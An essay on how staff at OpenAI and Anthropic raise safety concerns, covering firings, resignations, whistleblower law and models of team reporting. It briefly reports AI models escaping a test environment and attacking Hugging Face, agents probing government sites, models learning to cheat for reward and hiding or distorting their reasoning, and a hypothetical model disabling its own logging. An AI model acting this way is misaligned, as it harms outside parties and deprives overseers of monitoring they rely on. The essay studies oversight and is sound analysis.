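People at OpenAI tried all of these routes in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the company's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He warned in a memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024).

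Aschenbrenner later gave his own version, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He said the "leak" was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also said the memo was part of the reason he lost his job. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May. Two other safety researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already left that year. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their priorities for some time, so he had evidently objected inside the company first. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week.

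Days later, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. They were not allowed to tell anyone about the promise, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Until then, outsiders could not assume that a former employee who stayed silent had no concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in July that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

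In June, 13 people signed an open letter called "Right to Warn". VentureBeat reports that 11 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former researcher at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

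In July, according to The Washington Post, whistleblowers filed a formal complaint asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's employment agreements. They alleged that the agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to talk to them. Unlike most warnings about AI, this complaint alleged that the company had broken a particular law.

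Staff also complained about limits on what they could publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for advanced AI, resigned in October. According to Fortune (2024), he too objected to limits on his research, but he also thought that people often dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype. That concern can lead someone to leave even if they are not afraid to speak up.

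Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees joined an open letter in 2025 urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit parent's control of the company. After discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that May that the non-profit would stay in control. The letter may have helped, but the attorneys general could have blocked the plan, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to compromise.

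### Objecting inside the company

An internal objection usually becomes public only if someone tells a journalist, and people have more reason to do that when managers ignore them. For example, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

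Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The two employees said OpenAI had added no safeguards after their emails. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has special internal channels for such reports, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same story.

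Like the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, these employees had told people who could act, so greater willingness to report would not have helped. Better monitoring might not have stopped the attack. But OpenAI later introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, which suggests that its executives came to share the concern. The company estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The two employees' request would therefore have required substantial computing power as well as time.

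In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to the American radio station KFGO. The timing alone doesn't show why OpenAI fired her, since a company can have a genuine complaint about someone who has also opposed its plans.

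### Did objections lead OpenAI to pause training?

OpenAI's pause in some of its training, announced on 18 August 2026, is the best candidate for a decision that internal objections changed. The company had stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) of models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) and *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) both reported the pause, so it clearly happened.

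OpenAI said it paused the training run because of the attack on Hugging Face and because tests had suggested an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" abilities in cybersecurity, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* explains. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's own safety rules that requires stronger security. OpenAI did not cite objections from staff as a reason for the pause.

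Somebody still had to run those tests and report the result. That person probably didn't need much courage, because the company had decided in advance what such a result would mean. The rule had created what psychologists call a strong situation.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

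By then, staff were also putting pressure on the company. Altman had told employees at a meeting that OpenAI might try to agree on a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that this followed resignations and widely read warnings from former researchers. By early October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing with hundreds of colleagues is less frightening than objecting alone, and it shows everyone how many others agree. Seeing others object made students in the Palermo experiment far more willing to refuse.

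It is hard to tell how much the staff's views mattered. The incidents alone might have led to both pauses, and politicians and outside experts were also calling for caution. Some people online suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for disappointing training results.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

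Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source of a leak to the news site The Information. They say that they followed the working norms of the time, and that OpenAI used to encourage staff to consult independent safety organisations. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni had also worked on. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), all three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken.

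OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

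Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true if written policies forbade something that teams did every day. Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 involved much the same disagreement about whether sending material to outside researchers was a leak or ordinary work.

The firings could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Suppose the researcher with the three odd test runs knows someone at an outside evaluator who may have seen the same behaviour in other models. A phone call might settle in an hour whether the runs are a quirk, but she may not make it if she no longer knows whether it could get her fired. Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and may well have heard this from friends at the company. But they also have an interest in saying it, and nobody has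 published a survey of the remaining staff.

### Resigning in public

Several researchers gave their reasons publicly when they resigned in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports departures from both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over the plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought created "a potential for manipulating users". OpenAI had already promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers, but she was worried about the later effects of the incentives, which a promise about current adverts can't settle.

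Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was, including within the company, to let values govern actions. He didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing, so the company had little to investigate or deny.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company immediately replied to the AP's questions, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

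Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". By Near and Miceli's definition, he counts as a whistleblower only if the race itself is an "immoral or illegitimate" practice, which he evidently thinks it is. However, he did not reveal a hidden fact, as an employee who disclosed a suppressed test result would.

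Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public without resigning. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), two current employees supported his posts, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger apparently still had his job in late November. This is some evidence that people at Anthropic can criticise the industry openly, including Anthropic. But this may be easier for a senior researcher, especially when his chief executive has also called for slower development. Criticising a colleague's evaluation two days before a launch is also more personal than criticising the industry.

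David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October and explained why in The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and that this was becoming too dangerous as its models grew more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests.

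It is unclear how far Hitzig, Sharma, Coxon or Robinson pressed their concerns internally before they left, which makes their resignations hard to interpret. An employee might resign because managers ignored her, or because she concluded that no manager could fix a problem caused by competition between companies. Better internal reporting would have helped only in the first case.

### Talking to journalists anonymously

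*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be made public safely. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problems could be solved.

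The sources worried that training by reward can teach a model to cheat when cheating raises its score. They also said that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but that the most advanced models increasingly hide this reasoning or make it misleading. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would choose profits over safety.

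At least some of these concerns had already come up inside the companies, since the sources were describing internal debates. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to do more security work.

Anonymity protects sources from retaliation, but it means readers can't tell how many of the two dozen worked on safety, how many had objected to a manager, or how many worked at each company. Anonymity also makes the warning harder to act on. If the researcher described her three test runs to a journalist, she would probably have to leave out the details that could identify her, and an engineer would need those details to find the fault.

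### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. California's general law, for example, covers employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation. But a company can do something dangerous, such as testing a powerful model with too little monitoring, without breaking any law. "Right to Warn" calls ordinary protections insufficient because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

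The table compares three measures aimed at this gap or at AI companies more generally.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | In force since January 2026 | Protection for AI Act reports since August 2026 | Federal bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| People covered | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors | Employees and contractors |
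| Subject of the report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let foreigners obtain the technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Who may receive it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The employer or the authorities, and the public in some cases | The employer, the authorities or Congress |

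SB 53 can protect a warning about lawful conduct, but only if it concerns a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Hitzig's worry about manipulative advertising would not qualify, however many users it affected.

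SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee covered by the law can report a breach of the framework as a breach of SB 53. These developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates, and normally inform directors about the reports every quarter.

The researcher probably belongs to the group that SB 53 covers, since she tests models for safety. A model that switches off its own logging might be showing an early sign of escaping control. However, she needs reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger, and she has only 3 strange runs out of 200. If she tells her manager that she doesn't know what the runs mean, it is doubtful whether the law protects her. That is unfortunate because doubts about seriousness or proof were among the clearer predictors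 of silence in the survey of US federal employees.

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or an outside safety organisation. If Coxon or Robinson had published the same criticism while still employed, this law would not have stopped their employers from firing them for it. European law, by contrast, can protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

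Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so inadequate precautions that are legal in California may breach the law in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report, but a European court might be unable to protect her job.

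The federal bill would cover a wider range of dangers than SB 53. It has no threshold of 50 casualties, and it would have covered Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign theft. It would also stop employers from making people sign away their rights. But it would not protect someone merely for telling a newspaper that AI development is too fast.

### What companies promise

Companies can offer protection where the law doesn't by promising not to punish warnings about lawful conduct. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and its staff can use an anonymous hotline. In that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

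Such promises cover criticism more clearly than confidential evidence. An employee may be free to say that a model is unsafe but not to share the test results needed to convince others. If staff can't tell permitted consultation from a leak, as the three researchers say happened at OpenAI, a written promise may not reassure them.

### What the public record leaves out

When an internal warning works, people outside the company usually don't hear about it. Suppose 40 employees each warn a manager about a different serious problem. Managers fix 30 of the problems, and two of the ten employees whose warnings failed go to the press. Newspaper readers would hear of two ignored warnings, even though three out of four warnings worked. They would see the same two stories if managers had fixed only five problems and two of the other 35 employees had gone to the press.

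Readers of either version would not learn about the 60 employees who said nothing. Nobody can calculate how likely staff at OpenAI or Anthropic are to report a serious problem without knowing how many of them noticed one. The larger number of public cases at OpenAI also doesn't prove that its staff have more to complain about or that its managers listen less. As with Edmondson's hospital units, people may disclose more where they feel safer doing so. OpenAI's staff may also attract more attention from journalists.

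None of these cases shows what kind of person speaks up, because nobody has published personality scores for the people involved. How they write is not a reliable guide to their personalities. Coxon accused two companies of gambling with people's lives, while Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. Coxon sounds blunter, but both men resigned within a month of each other over much the same danger. Even if both took a personality questionnaire now, researchers would also need scores from colleagues who had seen the same things and stayed silent.

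## How does a team's mix of people change whether a problem is reported?

A company can learn about a serious problem from a single employee, even if everyone else who noticed it keeps quiet. A team of mostly timid people may therefore report problems fairly reliably if enough of them notice each problem, or if one of them is bold. Nobody has measured how likely people in AI safety teams are to report problems, so the numbers in the model below are illustrative, but the model can still show which differences between teams might matter.

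### Eight people who notice the same problem

Suppose that eight people have seen the three odd test runs, and that each has a 10% chance of telling someone who can act. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight stay silent is 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so the chance of at least one report is 0.57. More generally, if n people notice a problem and their reporting probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one report is

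1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The 10% is close to the share of students in Amsterdam who reported the experimenter. Employees in workplace surveys reported more often, and at the Australian rate of 39%, the chance that at least one team member reports the problem would be 98%. A lower rate seems more realistic for an ambiguous test result than for bullying or favouritism, but the 10% is a guess.

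A team is slightly more likely to report a problem if its members differ in their willingness to report, even if the average stays the same. If all eight members have a 10% chance of reporting, the team's chance is 0.57. If six have a 5% chance and two have a 25% chance, it rises to 0.59. Shifting willingness between two equally willing people lowers the chance that both stay silent by the square of the amount shifted, which is tiny for small shifts. For example, two people who each have a 10% chance of reporting both stay silent 81% of the time, but if one has a 20% chance and the other never reports, both stay silent 80% of the time. Only extreme differences have a large effect, such as one person with an 80% chance and seven who never report, which would give the team a chance of 0.80.

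The model gives a lower chance of a report if people's decisions depend on something they share. Suppose the team is in an open mood half the time, when each person has a 19% chance of reporting, and each has a 1% chance the rest of the time. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of eight people reports is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.81⁸) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.99⁸) = 0.45. The mood could come from how the manager reacted to the last objection, or from a shared belief that the launch is worth the risk. With twenty witnesses, the chance rises only to 0.58, compared with 0.88 if they decided independently.

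A manager can easily dismiss a lone objector, so the table also shows the chance that at least two people report the problem. Its last two rows cover teams selected for agreeableness.

| Team of eight | At least one report | At least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 10% chance | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Six have a 5% chance and two have a 25% chance | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Shared mood: everyone has a 19% or a 1% chance | 0.45 | 0.23 |
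| Chosen from the more agreeable half, r = −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Chosen from the more agreeable half, r = −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

All of this assumes that eight people noticed the problem. If only four had noticed it, the first team's chance of reporting it would fall from 0.57 to 0.34, slightly below the worst case in the table. Hiring people who all look at the same things could lose an employer as many warnings as hiring people who are too timid to speak.

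### What selecting agreeable people would do

People in the more agreeable half of a population score, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations above the population mean in agreeableness. Reporting is a yes-or-no outcome, so if people report 10% of the time, its standard deviation is √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.3. Hiring only from the more agreeable half therefore changes the average reporting probability by about r × 0.3 × 0.8, where r is the correlation between agreeableness and reporting.

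The first estimate in the table sets r to −0.05, the figure Fischer and colleagues give for the Norwegian survey. The average reporting probability then falls from 10% to 8.8%, and the chance that at least one person on the team reports the problem falls from 57% to 52%. Adding a ninth witness would almost make up for the loss.

The second estimate assumes a link of −0.20 between agreeableness and reporting, which is stronger than any of the whistleblowing studies found. The average probability that a witness reports would fall to 5.2%, and the chance that at least one of the team's eight witnesses reports would fall to 0.35. The company would need sixteen witnesses to get back to 0.57. The effect is even larger if managers ignore lone objectors, because the chance of at least two reports falls by about two thirds.

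Real selection is almost certainly weaker than this. Alignment researchers don't score higher on agreeableness than the general population, and three small preferences in recruitment and retention might raise a team's average by 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.8. With selection that weak, a correlation of −0.05 would lower the team's chance of reporting the problem to 0.56, and even a correlation of −0.20 would lower it only to 0.52. AI companies would therefore lose many warnings by hiring agreeable people only if the correlation were stronger than researchers have found and selection were stronger than the survey of alignment researchers suggests.

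The calculation also treats each person's willingness to report as fixed. In a real team, it depends on what the others know and do.

### When everyone knows

People may be less likely to report a problem if they think that others know about it too. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The voice bystander effect* with a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, a laboratory experiment with 163 undergraduates, and a scenario given to 440 working adults. According to Maryland Smith Research (2019), each employee became less willing to raise a problem when several people knew about it. This held even after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference.

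The effect can be large enough to make a report less likely with eight witnesses than with one. Suppose someone who believed she was the only witness would have a 40% chance of reporting. Eight witnesses would be less likely to produce a report if each had less than about a 6% chance of reporting. It is unclear whether real teams ever reach that point, because the result concerns each person's willingness to report, not whether anyone on the team does.

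Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when colleagues have good relationships with their managers, and report evidence for this. If everyone on the team gets on well with the boss, each person can reasonably assume that someone else has already mentioned the problem. A friendly team with an approachable manager could therefore miss a warning that a less friendly one would give. The manager could reduce this risk by making one person responsible for each unexplained result, so that the researcher would know nobody else was going to raise the three test runs.

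Hearing a colleague speak up seems to have the opposite effect. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* combined an experiment with a study that repeatedly asked employees about their experiences as they worked. When a co-worker spoke up, observers felt more inspired and then spoke up more themselves. This agrees with the Palermo experiment, where far more students refused after two others had objected.

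Suppose that, in the model, hearing one objection raises everyone else's chance of objecting from 10% to 30%. The chance that anyone objects is still 57%, but if someone does, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the other seven will join in. The chance of two or more objections therefore rises from 19% to about 52%.

The first person to speak is therefore especially valuable. In the varied team, there is a 0.44 chance that at least one of the two bolder members objects, and the six quieter ones might then support the objection. An objection at the release meeting could draw that support, but a private email to the manager would not, because nobody else would know about it. Objecting at the meeting is more frightening, however.

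### Are agreeable teams better or worse?

Researchers have studied how a team's mix of personalities relates to its performance far more than to reporting. The performance results seem to favour agreeable teams. *Personality and Team Performance* (Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues, 2006) pooled studies of up to 527 teams. Teams with higher average agreeableness performed better, with a corrected correlation of 0.24. The correlation was 0.51 among professional teams, such as flight crews, customer-service staff and people laying underground cables, and 0.02 among student teams.

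The professionals had mostly worked together for one to four years, while some student teams existed for less than an hour. Getting on with colleagues probably matters more when people have to keep working together. But the professional and student teams also did different types of tasks, and Peeters and colleagues say they can't tell which difference was responsible.

Teams whose members differed more in agreeableness performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.12), but variety itself may not be the cause. These teams also tended to have lower average agreeableness (−0.36). Since average agreeableness correlates with performance at 0.24, the lower average alone would be expected to produce a correlation of about 0.24 × −0.36 = −0.09, which is most of the −0.12.

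A single disagreeable member may be enough to hurt a team's performance. Bell's *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance* (2007), another meta-analysis, found that the agreeableness score of a team's least agreeable member strongly predicted performance in workplaces, but that personality made almost no difference in the laboratory. *Group Personality Composition and Performance in Military Service Teams*, by Halfhill, Nielsen and colleagues, found that among the 47 military teams mentioned earlier, those whose least agreeable member was more agreeable got better ratings. These results count against the idea that a safety team should recruit one abrasive person to keep the others honest.

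However, the raters were mostly the teams' supervisors or instructors. A supervisor may be pleased with a team that finishes on time and never brings bad news, and may not learn for years, if ever, that the team ignored a serious fault. Individual employees who give more warnings tend to get lower ratings, so a team of them might too.

The extraversion results are a good reason to doubt that these ratings capture warnings at all. Extraversion has the clearest link to speaking up of any Big Five trait, yet teams with more extraverted members performed no better (0.04). If supervisors valued warnings highly, or if warnings quickly improved results, those teams should have had some advantage.

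For *Team Players and Collective Performance*, Bradley, Baur and colleagues (2013) collected data from 107 project teams five times over four months. More agreeable teams communicated better and later became more cohesive, and both helped to explain their better performance. But agreeableness helped only teams that worked face to face, not those that relied on email, phone calls and messages, as many research teams do.

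Bradley and colleagues also argue that agreeable people encourage their teammates to contribute and make it safer for them to share information. If so, an agreeable colleague may say little about a problem herself but make others more likely to mention it. In the first selection example, hiring agreeable people lowered each person's probability of reporting a problem from 10% to 8.8%. A small improvement in how safe everyone felt could make up for that drop. In the second example, the probability fell to 5.2%, so feeling safer would have to nearly double it to bring it back to 10%.

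Nobody has tested whether agreeable teams raise more warnings about serious harm. Better communication might include such warnings, or just more frequent and polite discussion of everything else. Cohesion could also make an objection feel more like a betrayal. The researcher might easily tell her kind colleagues over lunch about the three test runs, but still find it hard to ask them to give up a launch they have all worked towards.

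### When disagreement helps

Researchers distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work itself, from relationship conflict, which is friction between people. Three meta-analyses found no overall benefit from task conflict, but they differ on how strongly it is linked to worse team performance. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found a corrected correlation of −0.23, while a larger meta-analysis in 2012 found −0.01. The latest, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* by Yuan, Yin and Sun, pooled 268 samples and found −0.09 for task conflict and −0.28 for relationship conflict. Conflict over status within the team had the strongest negative link (−0.38).

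The correlation between task conflict and team performance varies widely around its average. In most settings it lies between −0.48 and 0.30, so arguing about the work goes with clearly worse performance in some teams and clearly better performance in others. Yuan and colleagues found that the correlation was more negative in samples where task conflict tended to occur together with relationship conflict. People in those samples were probably arguing about the work and about each other at once.

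The link between conflict and performance was also more negative when team members rated their own performance, and when researchers measured both at the same time. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from mood, since people who have just argued may judge everything more harshly. Teams may also argue more because their work is going badly.

A lot depends on whether the researcher's colleagues hear "these three runs need explaining" or "you wrote bad logging code". They are more likely to hear the second from a quarrelsome critic, and Bradley and colleagues cite earlier work linking agreeableness to less conflict within teams.

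Disagreement should be most useful when each person has only part of the information. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose one of four job candidates. They divided the information so that members could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Dissent made good decisions more likely, probably because people who disagree have to explain their reasons, and those reasons include facts the others lack.

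A safety evaluation can easily create such a puzzle. The researcher has her three runs. Someone on another team may have seen an unexplained gap in a different log, and a third person may know about a recent change to the model's training. None of these facts is alarming alone. If all three come to the release meeting expecting the launch to go ahead, they may never mention what they know, even though none of them is knowingly withholding a concern.

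The simple model leaves out this kind of failure because it assumes each witness already recognises the problem. Groups can make it worse by searching selectively for evidence. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey describe how groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. A team that wants to launch will probably look harder for reasons to dismiss the three runs as a quirk than for a fourth run.

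Dissent does little if nobody takes it seriously. *The creating force of minority dissent* (2008), a review, argues that a dissenting minority makes a group more creative when the majority cares about the group's success and is willing to think hard about what it hears. *Team innovation and effectiveness* (2002) similarly predicts that dissent leads to innovation only in teams that openly discuss their goals and methods and change them when necessary. *Innovation in top management teams* (2014) proposes that chief executives can help by making their teams feel safe.

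These works are mostly about new ideas, but the reasoning should apply at least as strongly to warnings. Warnings are harder to welcome than new ideas, and a team that never reconsiders its plans has little use for someone who keeps finding problems with them.

### Appointing a critic

A company could avoid relying on anyone's personality by making objections part of someone's job. If one of the eight people in the model becomes the official critic, and this raises her chance of reporting a problem she has noticed from 10% to 80%, the team's chance of at least one report rises from 57% to 90%. Even in the team with a correlation of −0.20, it would be 86%. Any realistic shift in the team's average agreeableness would have a much smaller effect.

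A team may not listen to someone who reports a problem. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere critics with devil's advocates, who argue against a decision because they were asked to. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant joined three other people to discuss how much compensation to award in a case. The researchers had written the other three people's arguments in advance. At first, at least two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low.

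In one version the third person agreed as well. In the other versions he argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in their effect had to come from whether participants thought he was sincere. Afterwards, each participant listed her thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them and separated her own ideas from those she had picked up from the others.

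The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held, while sincere dissent was better at getting them to consider other views. In a second experiment, Nemeth's team measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions to a problem, and sincere dissent again worked better than a devil's advocate.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree, so they have less reason to question themselves. She also said that one person who challenges an otherwise unanimous majority can free others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. A sincere but mistaken objection may therefore help the next person raise a real problem.

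An assigned critic is probably still better than none. De Dreu and Weingart cite Schwenk's 1990 summary of research, in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Nemeth mainly compared assigned critics with sincere dissenters, and a manager can't order sincere dissent.

The form of criticism matters too. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, who criticised the proposed plan, and others used a method that sets two opposing plans against each other. The devil's advocate groups based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to finish. Better assumptions would be worth the extra time early in a project, but the delay would be harder to accept two days before a release.

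A manager could get some of the benefits of both kinds of critic by appointing someone who already has doubts. If he asked everyone to write down their main worry before the release meeting, he might find out about the three test runs and ask the researcher to argue for a delay. She would then be doing her job and saying what she believed. An official critic who can't find anything wrong has to invent objections, and her colleagues may learn to ignore her.

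The critic also has to know about the problem. The figure of 0.90 depends on her being one of the eight people who saw the runs. If she reads only the final report and nobody has told her about the runs, her willingness to object won't help.

### The cost of false alarms

So far, every report in the model has been about a serious problem. But most odd test results are harmless, and people who are quick to report problems may also report many that don't exist. Suppose a team of eight notices 100 odd results in a year, 5 of them serious, and each person has a 10% chance of reporting a serious one and a 2% chance of reporting a harmless one.

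The team will then report about 5 × 0.57 = 3 of the serious issues. The chance that at least one of the eight reports a given harmless issue is 1 − 0.98⁸ = 0.15, so the team will also report about 95 × 0.15 = 14 harmless ones. Each person is five times as likely to report a given serious issue as a given harmless one, but harmless issues outnumber serious ones 19 to 1, so only about one in six of the issues reported is serious.

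The next table shows how this balance would change with different people or rules. The figures are again illustrative and assume that people decide independently.

| Team or rule | Serious issues raised, out of 5 | Harmless issues raised, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Everyone is twice as likely to report anything | 4.2 | 26.5 |
| Everyone is twice as likely to report serious issues only | 4.2 | 14.2 |
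| One member is an official critic (80% for serious issues, 20% for harmless ones) | 4.5 | 29.0 |
| The manager counts only issues that two or more people raise | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Hiring bolder people is likely to produce something like the second row, where the company hears of one or two additional serious problems but also twelve additional harmless ones. The third row is much better, but it requires people who are better at judging which results matter, and a personality test is unlikely to find them. Technical skill and time to investigate would probably help more.

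The last row shows why a manager should be careful about waiting for a second opinion. If he ignores every concern that only one person raises, he misses four of the five serious problems. The rule still looks sensible because about half of the remaining alarms are real. A manager who has dealt with a dozen false alarms might start following this rule without noticing, and he would have little reason to change it until something went wrong.

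False alarms can also make people less likely to report problems. If the researcher delays a launch for a week and the three runs turn out to be a quirk, her colleagues may be less patient next time, and she may wait until she has stronger evidence. That caution will prevent some false alarms, but it will also stop some real warnings.

It is hard to say whether agreeable people would be better or worse at catching serious problems without wasting time on false alarms, because the usual questionnaires measure how much employees speak up but not whether they were right. If agreeable people raise fewer concerns of every kind, a team of them would miss more serious problems but also waste less time. If they hold back only when a concern would embarrass a colleague, the missing warnings could be the important ones, because somebody often has an interest in hiding an embarrassing mistake.

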